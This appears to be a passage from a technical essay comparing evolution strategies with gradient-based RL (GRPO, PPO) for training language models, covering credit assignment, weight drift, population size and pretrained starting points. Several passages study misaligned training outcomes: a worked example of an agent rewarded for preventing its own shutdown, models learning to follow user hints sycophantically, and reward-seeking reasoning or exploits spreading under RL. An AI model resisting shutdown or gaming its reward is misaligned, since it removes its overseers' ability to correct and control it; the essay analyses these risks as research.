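GRPO's success with such coarse credit raises the question of whether temporal credit matters much for language models. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that GRPO loses less than it seems to by assigning credit so coarsely, because the value networks in PPO work badly. These networks ranked alternative next steps in a mathematical argument barely better than chance.

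Instead of a value network, their own method stops partway through an answer, has the model finish it several times, and uses the share of correct endings as V. In the arithmetic example, six of ten continuations might succeed from just before the mistake and one of ten from just after it. On school-level and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion weights, this method beat both PPO and GRPO. It matched their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

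Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so GRPO spreads its credit over many tokens that made little difference. When models had the same accuracy on training problems, those trained with better credit assignment were more accurate on new problems. Temporal credit can therefore affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. *DeepSeekMath* similarly reports that GRPO did better when it scored each reasoning step than when it scored only the outcome.

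The problem grows with the length of the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, reports that answers range from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and that runs by agents that browse the web or write software often exceed 100,000. If an agent makes one wrong tool call in its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. The survey covers 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for assigning credit more precisely. Much research on language models is thus moving away from scoring only whole episodes, as evolution does.

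Zhang proves that a record of what an agent read, did and earned sometimes cannot show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time, and an agent presses button A whenever it is on and button B whenever it is off, and always succeeds. The record is equally consistent with A or B being the better button on average. To find out which is better, an experimenter would have to return to the same state and press the other button, which is easy with a half-finished text but often impossible on a live website. A whole-episode score avoids this problem because it only requires running the agent and measuring how well it does.

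### Which traits each kind of credit favours

Finer temporal credit does not change what counts as success. An advantage measures a step's effect on all the reward still to come, so a step that raises only the reward at the end still gets credit for it. GRPO gives every step in an episode the same credit. Apart from the effects of its standardisation and its limits on each update, this pushes in roughly the same direction on average, but with more noise. Accurate step-level credit without discounting therefore cannot remove a behaviour that raises the expected score. This conclusion comes from the formulas, not from experiments, and so do the predictions below about untested behaviours.

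Some behaviours, such as an early sacrifice for a distant gain, are nevertheless much easier to reward with a whole-episode score. If a game agent gives up points now for a larger reward 1,000 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the gain almost worthless, whereas ES counts it in full. Milano and Nolfi also note that rare rewards are not a problem for evolutionary methods. Discounting matters less for language models, since RL on their answers often doesn't use it.

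Another kind is rewarded only if the agent makes the same unusual choice many times. If a strategy requires 20 such choices, each with a probability of 0.1, independent sampling would produce all 20 with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but a single change in the weights could make all of them the network's preferred actions. The difference between sampling and changing the weights is probably smaller in language models, because each token depends on the earlier ones, and a model that begins an answer in an unusual style tends to continue in it.

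Accurate step-level credit can avoid reinforcing steps that accompany success without contributing to it. If a correct answer opens with a compliment to the user, for example, GRPO reinforces the compliment along with the calculation. A compliment that has no effect on correctness appears equally often in right and wrong answers to the same question, so its rewards and penalties cancel out over a long run. Over a short run, however, chance can make it more common. A method that compares the odds of success before and after the compliment would give it almost no credit.

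Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study untargeted traits that spread because they go along with success. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of ω × Δs

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The last term covers changes in s for the same answer, and it is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer's text. Such a trait therefore spreads when the answers that show it become more probable. The equation closely matched how traits changed during GRPO training, but this is weak evidence that GRPO resembles natural selection, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and would hold for any training method, including ES.

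Soubki and colleagues' experiment on the tendency to go along with a user's suggestion is more informative. They trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt that named one of the four options, and based the reward only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is no better than guessing among four options).

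More precise temporal credit would not have prevented the model from learning to follow hints, because it answered with a single letter and so made only one decision. Following a hint that is usually right also raises the model's expected reward, unless it can do the sum. The habit comes from the training problems and the reward, which would be the same for an evolved model. ES should therefore produce the same habit if it trains on the same hints for long enough.

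Longer answers leave more room for passengers, but these can be hard to identify. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies Qwen3-8B, a model that can either answer directly or reason at length first. RL moved it toward the style of its reasoning mode even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Among answers to the same question, those that GRPO reinforced were more like reasoning than those it penalised. Step-level credit would remove this style only where it does not help the model find the answer, and the correlation alone does not show where it helps.

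The lack of structural credit in ES could produce a different kind of passenger. A mutated copy that does well at arithmetic may also write French differently, and the ES update includes a share of both changes. Backpropagation from arithmetic answers changes only weights that affected those answers, but this can still have side effects because the same weights often serve several purposes. Animal breeding also selects whole individuals. Soubki and colleagues recall the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes for tameness alone and within a few generations also got floppy ears and curled tails.

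If a drive, such as a persistent tendency to avoid being stopped, helps an agent finish its tasks, it is probably reinforced for that effect rather than carried along as a passenger. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when nobody interrupts it, but has a 20% chance of being shut down first, which counts as failure. Its overall chance of success is 0.72. An action that prevents the shutdown raises this to 0.90, so accurate step-level credit gives that action +0.18. GRPO and ES would also reinforce the action, but less precisely. With finer credit, an agent could therefore learn sooner to resist shutdown. To discourage the action, developers would have to change the score, for example by having a judge penalise it.

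Pretraining is different, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. A model cannot improve its later scores by influencing what comes next, so pretraining does not directly reward acting on the world for a later benefit. A model may still learn to imitate people who act that way.

For RL, the range of training tasks may matter more than the timing of credit. The blog post *Physics of RL* starts from the idea that any pattern of reasoning that correlates with high reward will grow during training. In its toy model, reasoning aimed at reward itself can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. This growth depends on the correlation with reward, which can exist whether credit is fine or coarse.

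The length of the episode also limits which drives can improve the score. An animal's score continues through its descendants, but a robot whose score stops after one minute gains nothing by saving its battery for the next day. Longer episodes would reward more behaviour with delayed benefits, under both RL and ES.

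## Do population size and network size change what is found?

Network size and population size both affect what is found. Findings about evolved networks come from controllers with a few dozen connections and from language models with billions of weights. A large population finds rare solutions more often. The ratio of weights to mutants determines how much of an evolution strategies (ES) step is noise, and in a language model nearly all of the step is noise. An evolved language model therefore drifts far from its starting weights in directions that selection did not favor.

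### From dozens of weights to billions

A network with tens of connections can solve the Hard Maze, a standard neuroevolution task in which a robot navigates with distance sensors. The largest evolved robot controllers that Such and colleagues knew of in 2017 had 800 and 1,560 weights. Their own networks were over a hundred times as large, including one for a version of the maze in which the input is an image. Work on language models uses far larger networks with far smaller populations. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used evolution strategies (ES) with 30 mutants per step on a model with four billion weights.

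| Network and method | Weights | Mutants per step | Weights per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, genetic algorithm | 167,000 | 12,500 | 13 |
| Image maze, genetic algorithm | 4 million | 20,000 | 200 |
| Digit recognition, ES | 3.3 million | 10,000 | 330 |
| Atari, genetic algorithm | 4 million | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Language model, ES | 4 billion | 30 | 134 million |

Large populations are hard to run in language models because every mutant needs its own random number for every weight. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced how many are needed by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. They used this method to train a language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. Thirty mutants can be enough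 for a pretrained model.

A large population is more likely to contain a good network by chance. If one random network in 1,000 plays a game well, a population of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including such a network, and a population of 30 has a 3% chance. In the Atari games Skiing and Venture, Such and colleagues' first generation, before any selection, beat the final score of DQN, a gradient-based RL method. In Frostbite, one randomly generated network jumped across moving ice floes, built an igloo and walked into it. It scored 3,620, against an average of 797 for DQN. The comparison favours random search somewhat, since DQN trained on a fifth as many game frames.

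A genetic algorithm can copy a rare high-scoring network whole, whereas ES takes only a small step toward it because it averages over all its mutants. Gradient-based RL improves a single network from its starting point. An exploit that a genetic algorithm picked out of thousands of random networks may therefore never appear in gradient training, even if the scoring rule rewards it equally in both.

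### What the genome encodes

In most neuroevolution, the genome is a list of the network's weights. Some methods, including the NEAT extension HyperNEAT, use an indirect encoding, in which one gene affects many weights. Such and colleagues found a way to store a network of four million weights in a few thousand bytes by recording only the random seeds that produced the starting weights and each later mutation. This shortens the record, but selection still acts on all four million weights.

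An animal's genome cannot specify the strength of each connection in its brain. Steve Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, puts the human genome at under one gigabyte and the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, at over 100 trillion. That is at least 12,500 connections for every bit of genome. The number of connections is only a rough guide to how much a brain stores, as Byrnes acknowledges, but the gap is so wide that natural evolution must have produced mainly a learning system, with people learning almost all their knowledge during their lives.

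Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a training program, a person's lifetime learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who write the code, and gradient descent to learning within a life. Byrnes also doubts that anyone will automate the engineers' part by searching blindly over learning algorithms, because testing each candidate would mean letting it learn about the world from scratch, which would probably take weeks or months at least.

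Quintin Pope makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that outpaces its developers' safety methods. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew explosively although their genes changed little. Pope attributes this growth to the way natural evolution loses what each generation learns. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, but evolution then makes only one small change to the genes, and the next generation starts learning from nothing. Once culture let people pass on even a small part of what they had learned, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI developers don't delete a model's learning after every training step, so they can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve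 it.

Pope also concludes that the difference in behaviour between people today and their distant ancestors is weak evidence about how one trained network behaves when its surroundings change. Some writers treat this difference as a case of a trained system going wrong in an unfamiliar environment. But people today also learned in the modern environment, so they are a new training run of the same learning system.

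Both objections depend on two levels, with evolution shaping a learner and the learner then shaping behaviour. Most neuroevolution has only one level. Selection acts directly on an evolved walker's weights, which stay fixed while it walks, and its offspring inherit the whole gait. In this respect neuroevolution is closer to AI training than to natural evolution, so the objections of Byrnes and Pope apply much less to it. They apply in full when researchers evolve a learning rule, which then sets the weights during each agent's life. Sarkar and colleagues list several projects that use evolution for such "meta-learning". Findings from these projects should be kept separate from findings about evolved weights.

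The distinction is less clear for language models. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, an early large language model, is in a sense a learning algorithm found by automated search, since it can learn from the text in its prompt. But Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning can build up knowledge indefinitely without further training.

### How far noise carries a large network

Hoy and colleagues worked out how far ES would move a network's weights if no mutation had any effect on the score. They assume that the scores still vary a little by luck. They start from the ES update given earlier, in which one weight changes at each step by (α / N) × the sum over mutants of z × ε. Here α is the step size, and z and ε are again a mutant's standardised score and its noise. The expected size of the movement follows in four steps:

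1. If the scores have nothing to do with the noise, the average change is zero. Each ε has a variance of 1, so the variance of the change is (α²/N²) × the sum of z².
2. Standardising the scores makes the sum of z² equal to N, whatever the scores were. The variance per step is therefore α²/N.
3. The noise is new at every step, so the variances add up. After T steps, the variance is α²T/N.
4. The squared distance that the whole network has moved is the sum over all d weights, which has an expected value of **α²Td/N**.

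For a training run on one real task, Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30, with d about 4 billion. These values give an expected squared distance of about 7,540, whose square root is about 87. The measured distance after training was 87.28.

The formula also held over longer runs. Hoy and colleagues trained the same model on three further tasks for 100 steps each, and its distance from the original model grew to 122.76, 149.99 and 173.00. These distances are all within 1% of what a random walk would give (87.28 multiplied by √2, √3 and √4), so changing the task had almost no effect on the growth. In separate runs of 500 steps on two models, the squared distance grew within 4% of the predicted rate.

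Network size affects how many weights can drift without lowering the score, but not how far any one weight drifts (typically 0.0014 after 100 steps at these settings). Hoy and colleagues found that the large weight matrices, which hold nearly all the weights, followed the random-walk formula closely, but most of the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers did not. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if selection were keeping them near values the task required.

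The same theory gives the share of a step that follows the gradient. On a landscape with a constant slope, the gradient's share of the squared length of a step is:

(1 + (N + 1)s) / (d + (N + 1)s)

The quantity s is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the slope rather than luck. Even with s = 1, the gradient direction accounts for about 32 in 4 billion of the step's squared length, or about 1/11,000 of its length. For the digit-recognition network in the table, the formula gives at most 5.5% by length, which is consistent with the 3.9% correlation that Zhang and colleagues measured.

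Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, reached a similar result by calculating the error in the ES estimate of the gradient. If the score changes linearly near the current weights, the expected squared error for an m by n weight matrix is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, where N is the number of random directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 30 directions, the error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. The noise that Sarkar and colleagues use to reduce computation adds less than 0.1% to the squared error for a matrix of this size.

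Such noisy steps can still improve a model, because the part along the gradient accumulates and most of the random part has little effect on the task. The distance of 87 is also less of a concern because, with σ = 0.0015, each mutant is about 95 from its parent. If the model could not tolerate random changes of this size, none of its mutants would have been useful.

A larger population would shrink the drift. At the same step size, 100 times as many mutants would reduce it from 87 to 8.7, and reducing it to 1 would take about 226,000 mutants per step. Sarkar and colleagues reached populations of that size, so heavy drift comes from small populations rather than from ES in general.

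### ES and GRPO on the same four tasks

Hoy and colleagues used these runs to compare ES with GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a freely available model, on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), with 200 training questions for each task. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but they turned this off to make the comparison cleaner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on a single task.

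| Task | Original model | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

After 100 steps, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on three tasks and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for those 100 steps, and 11 times as much for 300 steps.

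ES changed the weights far more than GRPO did. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on the four tasks in turn, GRPO had moved its weights by 1.00 after the first task and 1.84 after the last. ES had moved them 87 to 107 times as far at every stage. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for ES.

The two methods also moved in almost unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between the directions was 0.0001 to 0.0003, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Hoy and colleagues suggest this is because both methods make similar progress on the task and ES adds a long random walk.

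The measurements support only part of this explanation. If the ES change after the first task had consisted of the whole GRPO change plus unrelated noise, the cosine between the two changes would have been the ratio of their lengths, 1.00/87.28, or about 0.011. The measured cosine was about a hundredth of that, though still about six times what two random directions would typically give. ES therefore moved only about 1% as far as GRPO along GRPO's direction, yet it reached the same accuracy on Countdown. Either most of GRPO's movement was unnecessary, or ES found different changes that worked equally well.

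Despite this distance, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier of low accuracy between the ES and GRPO models. They blended the two models' weights in different proportions, moving along a straight line from one to the other. Accuracy stayed close to, or above, what the two endpoints would suggest, whereas it would have collapsed in between if the models had been on separate peaks. The models thus belong to one connected region of good solutions, but models within such a region can still behave differently on other tasks.

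To look for such differences, Hoy and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each round of training moved a model's output probabilities. Under ES, the average shift on the other three tasks was 53% as large as the shift on the task being trained, against 23% under GRPO. These figures are averages over three random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), with standard deviations of 41 and 11 percentage points, so the ranges overlap. Training on chemistry shifted the answers to BoolQ by 0.038 in the median GRPO run, but by 4.431 in one extreme run.

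A repeat on a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was inconclusive and used only one seed. By the end of training, ES had moved the model's outputs further from the original than GRPO had on Countdown, mathematics and, by a small margin, BoolQ. GRPO had moved them much further on chemistry, and its average shift over the four tasks was larger (1.04, against 0.85 for ES). Yet the model's weights drifted under ES as the formula predicts, so a long random walk through the weights does not necessarily mean a larger change in the outputs.

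Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four rounds of ES training but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues give no spread across seeds for either test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a drop of 3.7 points, but another ES run might lose more or less. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

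ES also lost more accuracy on the first task, Countdown. Its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end of the sequence, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across the three seeds, while accuracy under GRPO stayed at about 70%. In the single Llama run, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO.

Drift is a plausible cause of these losses. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights along the ES direction, its MMLU and IFEval scores fell much as they did along a random direction. Moving the same distance along the GRPO direction lowered the scores more, but GRPO training moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES did. Repeating the ES runs with a much larger population would be a good test, since it would reduce the drift without changing the task. Studies disagree about whether ES generally makes language models forget. Abdi,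 Gupta and colleagues (2026) report severe forgetting in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, while Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept their other skills.

Ba and colleagues also measured heavy drift, 41 to 44 times that of GRPO in four models. To test how much of it mattered, they reset the weights that had changed least to their original values. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, they could undo 92% of the changes and keep most of the improvement on the task. They conclude that a small set of larger changes accounts for the improvement.

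However, selection did not necessarily favour the larger changes. If every weight had drifted by Gaussian noise of the same variance, the largest 7.5% of changes would still account for about 37% of the squared distance, compared with 41% in this model. Most of the large changes could therefore be noise too, with a weak but useful signal spread among them.

### Does drift produce unselected traits?

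Biologists have long studied how a mutation that neither helps nor harms an organism can spread by chance, because its carriers happen to leave more offspring. Hoy and colleagues point out that the evolution of the H3N2 influenza virus also resembles a random walk.

Evolution strategies (ES) average their mutants, so doubling the population halves the variance of the drift. In nature, neutral changes build up at the same rate in large and small populations, because a population of N asexual organisms produces N times as many neutral mutations as a single lineage, but each has only a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to everyone.

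As in nature, population size does not affect the rate of neutral drift in a genetic algorithm without crossover. If mutations have no effect on the score, each one adds σ² to the variance of every weight in a lineage. With the σ of 0.002 that Such and colleagues used on Atari, each weight would typically drift by 0.063 over 1,000 mutations. ES with the settings of Hoy and colleagues would drift by 0.004 per weight in 1,000 steps.

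This drift comes from the noise of the search, so it fails the shared-cause test, and we should not expect it in gradient-trained networks. Gradient descent is also noisy, but if the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is zero on every training example, the gradient does not change that weight. When the new score does not depend on a trait the model already had, even an unwanted one, gradient descent is therefore more likely to preserve it, while ES with a small population is more likely to change it at random.

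Evolution is thus more likely than gradient training to produce unselected changes, at least in large networks, but not necessarily more likely to produce organised traits that nobody selected. Random changes can easily make a walker limp or make a language model lose some of its general knowledge. A drive such as avoiding shutdown would need many changes that work together, and random changes are much more likely to damage such a mechanism than to build one.

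Repeated runs can help show whether a trait came from drift. Drift takes a different path each time, so a trait that appears in one run out of twenty may well be an accident of the search. If it appears in most runs from different random seeds, it more likely comes from the score, the task or the starting network, and gradient training may share all three.

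## What changes when the search starts from a pretrained model?

Classic neuroevolution starts from random weights or, in NEAT, from a minimal network, so selection has to build almost everything the agent does. A language model starts post-training with many behaviours already learned from human text. It can do sums, write programs, flatter people and describe ways to cheat in a test, and post-training mostly changes how often it does each. The starting point may therefore matter more than whether post-training uses evolution or gradient descent.

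ES can add only a little information about a task to a pretrained model, because it learns about the task only through scores. Suppose it runs for 500 steps and scores 30 mutants per step on 800 questions, marking each answer right or wrong. Each score has 801 possible values, so it carries less than 10 bits. All 15,000 scores together carry at most about 18 kilobytes, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Nearly all of the finished model's knowledge must therefore come from pretraining. RL has a similar limit when it marks whole answers right or wrong, since each mark carries at most one bit.

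Gradient-based post-training can work with tiny changes to the model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes TinyLoRA, which trains very few parameters and shares them across the whole network. With GRPO, it keeps most of the reasoning gain of full fine-tuning. According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), training on rewards needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters than supervised training.

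### Random changes to pretrained weights

If pretraining has done most of the work, even a very crude search should be able to improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this with a method they call RandOpt:

1. The program makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and adds random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. It scores every copy on 200 training examples and keeps the best K, usually 50.
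3. The chosen copies answer each new question by majority vote.

No copy has offspring, so RandOpt amounts to a single generation of neuroevolution.

Gan and Isola also tested the copies individually. In the Qwen2.5 family of models, the share of random copies that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0% with half a billion weights to 64% with 32 billion. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. Most copies were specialists, in that the changes that helped most with one of the seven tasks tested tended to hurt performance on others.

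The method failed to improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and gave small gains at half a billion. The gains grew quickly from about 1.5 billion weights. Without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size, so a large network is not enough for the method to work.

A toy experiment suggests that the variety of the pretraining data affects whether random weight changes can improve a network. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then made 1,000 random changes to its weights. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such as sine waves, lines and square waves, the changed networks continued a test line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, which left little room for improvement. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the network's output.

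The main comparison covered language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. With equal training computation, RandOpt with 50 voters mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. However, the PPO and GRPO models answered each question only once. When Gan and Isola also gave PPO, GRPO and ES 50 votes, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-weight model, while a fast RandOpt run with 2,000 copies of the same model reached 70%. RandOpt was also much less effective when only the best copy answered.

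Part of the improvement was only in formatting. For a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved correctly but answered in a format the grader rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from better formatting.

### Do the gains need changes to the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains without changing any weights. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random amount to each score. One random draw might make "therefore" slightly more likely and "perhaps" slightly less likely in every answer. They then selected the best draws and combined the resulting answers by vote,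 as in RandOpt.

The table shows the percentage of questions that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, answered correctly. The sampling column is a simpler control without selection. The unchanged model answers each question 50 times with some randomness, and a vote among those answers decides the final one.

| Task | Original model | Sampling and vote | Random weights, selection and vote | Random output biases, selection and vote |
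|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| Chemistry | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

Voting alone accounts for most of the gain in this model. Selection adds more in weaker models, whose random answers are too often wrong for a vote to help. When Dufour and colleagues instead averaged the weights of the altered copies into one network, accuracy on Countdown rose only from 66.6% to 68.4%. Most of RandOpt's success therefore depends on having many copies vote, whereas ES and GRPO produce one improved model.

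These results weaken the claim that the gains come from expert networks close to the pretrained one, but they strengthen the case that pretraining supplied the abilities, because a fixed output bias can only change which of the existing continuations the model produces and can't teach it arithmetic.

Voting also doesn't explain why so many single perturbed copies of a large model matched or beat the original. Dufour and colleagues suggest that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the outputs. At a noise scale of 0.001, a calculation based on this idea correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token. The share fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola counted their successful copies at 0.005, so larger changes inside the network may have contributed there. Dufour and colleagues say there may still be useful structure near the pretrained weights.

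### Which abilities can a random search find?

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used gradient training to study the same question. They froze each model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which the model adds to its internal state for every input. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, adding these numbers raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices whose effect can vary with the input, reached 74.5%. Because the added numbers do not depend on the input, the frozen model must still compute each answer.

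Arbitrary rules, such as a made-up letter cipher, are an exception because the model can learn them only from the new data. Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of LoRA's effect that was the same for every input and measured how much of LoRA's gain remained. For rules that the models could already follow, such as copying a text, 92% of the gain remained, compared with 74% for arbitrary rules. Post-training can therefore add new information, even if it mostly draws on what the model already contains.

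The abilities available for selection also depend on how much pretraining the model has had. Gröger and colleagues repeated the training on versions of one 7-billion-weight model saved during pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, the push raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the push did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been pretrained on 105 billion tokens.

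They then tried random search, testing 300 changed copies each time and keeping the best 20. For 12 of the 18 models, at least some of these still beat the original on new GSM8K questions. The search did worse on nine narrower behaviours, such as answering in a set language or format, and succeeded on at least one of them in only eight models.

Whether random search succeeded depended on how precise the change had to be. Gröger and colleagues measured how much they could vary each trained push's strength and direction before it lost more than half of its effect. Random search never succeeded on the quarter of cases with the least room for error, and it succeeded on 17% of the quarter with the most. Gradient training had succeeded on all of these cases.

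The choice of optimizer matters less when many changes to the weights produce the same behaviour. If copies of a model with randomly perturbed weights often use an exploit, ES, GRPO and PPO will probably all find it when the score rewards it. If the exploit requires a precise change to the weights, gradient descent may find it where random search does not.

### Why 30 mutants can be enough

ES can improve models with billions of weights using about 30 mutants per step, as Qiu and colleagues showed, although almost all of each step is noise. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute this to low-dimensional curvature, which means that the score changes sharply when the weights move in a few "stiff" directions but very little when they move in most others. Similarly, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality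 Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a pretrained model in a small number of dimensions can work as well as adjusting all its weights.

Suppose only one direction matters. Mutants' movement in that direction follows a bell curve, so about 16% of them move more than one standard deviation the right way. With 30 mutants, that is about five, whether the model has a thousand weights or 7 billion. The mutants also move a lot in the other directions, but this does little damage, so their scores still show which way to move the weights.

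To test this, Liang and colleagues made 240 randomly altered copies of each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and calculated the expected gain from the best of N copies on three tasks. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for every model size. Some levelling off is inevitable, because the best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average only about half a standard deviation better than the best of 30. It is stronger evidence that larger models did not need more copies. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so it remains an inference.

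The same account explains why the training score often rises, peaks and then falls, as Liang and colleagues saw under both ES and GRPO. Progress in the stiff directions raises the score quickly and then stops, while noise keeps building up in the flat directions until it noticeably lowers the score.

ES can also keep improving a model when good mutants become rare. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 mutants scored worse than their parent at nearly every step, yet the parent kept improving. With so many weights, all mutants lie almost exactly the same distance from the parent, and their scores drop by about the same amount as a result. ES can still use the remaining differences between their scores to tell which directions are better.

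Averaging the mutations into one step then removes most of the loss. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the combined step is about an eleventh as long as a mutation. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the step causes less than 1% of the loss that a mutation does. In the ideal case, where scores contain no other noise, the step still moves half as far uphill as a mutant that is one standard deviation better than average.

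Dailey and colleagues saw the same effect in a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognise digits from a random start, so averaging can work without pretraining. Pretraining adds a starting point from which a short, noisy search can reach something useful.

By contrast, *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES is ineffective and unstable in language models because random directions are nearly at right angles to the useful one. The claim about random directions is correct, but the conclusion doesn't fit the gains that several groups have measured.

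### How the reward changes the number of mutants needed

Researchers have reported very different minimum populations for evolution strategies (ES). One earlier team fine-tuned language models with a single pair of opposite mutants, while Qiu and colleagues used 30 mutants. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) attributes much of this gap to how the teams scored the mutants. The team with one pair used the probability that the model gave to the correct text, which changes a little with almost any mutation. If the score only counts correct answers, two mutants can tie, which gives ES no information.

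For B questions, Cho and Han estimate the chance of a tie within a pair as:

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

Here p is the model's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the two mutants' right and wrong answers. For a 1.5-billion-weight model with 16 questions per step, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424, which gives a predicted tie rate of q = 0.19, the same as the measured rate. With two pairs, both tie only 3.6% of the time, but training still collapsed.

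Cho and Han traced the collapse to the way the program standardises scores. With only two pairs, standardising turns the results into +1 and −1, however small the gap between them. One lucky answer then moves the weights as far as a real improvement would. When they switched standardisation off, training with two pairs raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K to about 55%. Across three model sizes and two tasks, training collapsed every time with standardisation and never without it.

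But the smallest model, with half a billion weights, did not improve on GSM8K even without standardisation, although it did improve on an easier classification task. Cho and Han conclude that small populations work only if the model is already fairly good at the task. Evolution therefore doesn't always need a population of 30. The number needed depends on the reward, the update rule and what the model has already learned in pretraining.

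### Can evolution do the pretraining?

Evolution has trained a language model from scratch, but only a very small one. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL, their version of ES with noise that takes less compute, to train a six-layer recurrent network with 256 units per layer. All its weights are 8-bit integers, which suits ES because ES doesn't need smooth gradients. The network learned to predict the next character in MiniPile, a varied text dataset, from 16 sequences per step.

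With populations of up to about a million, the best network needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size, needed 3.58 bits. Guessing evenly among all possible bytes would take 8 bits, and today's large language models need less than 1.

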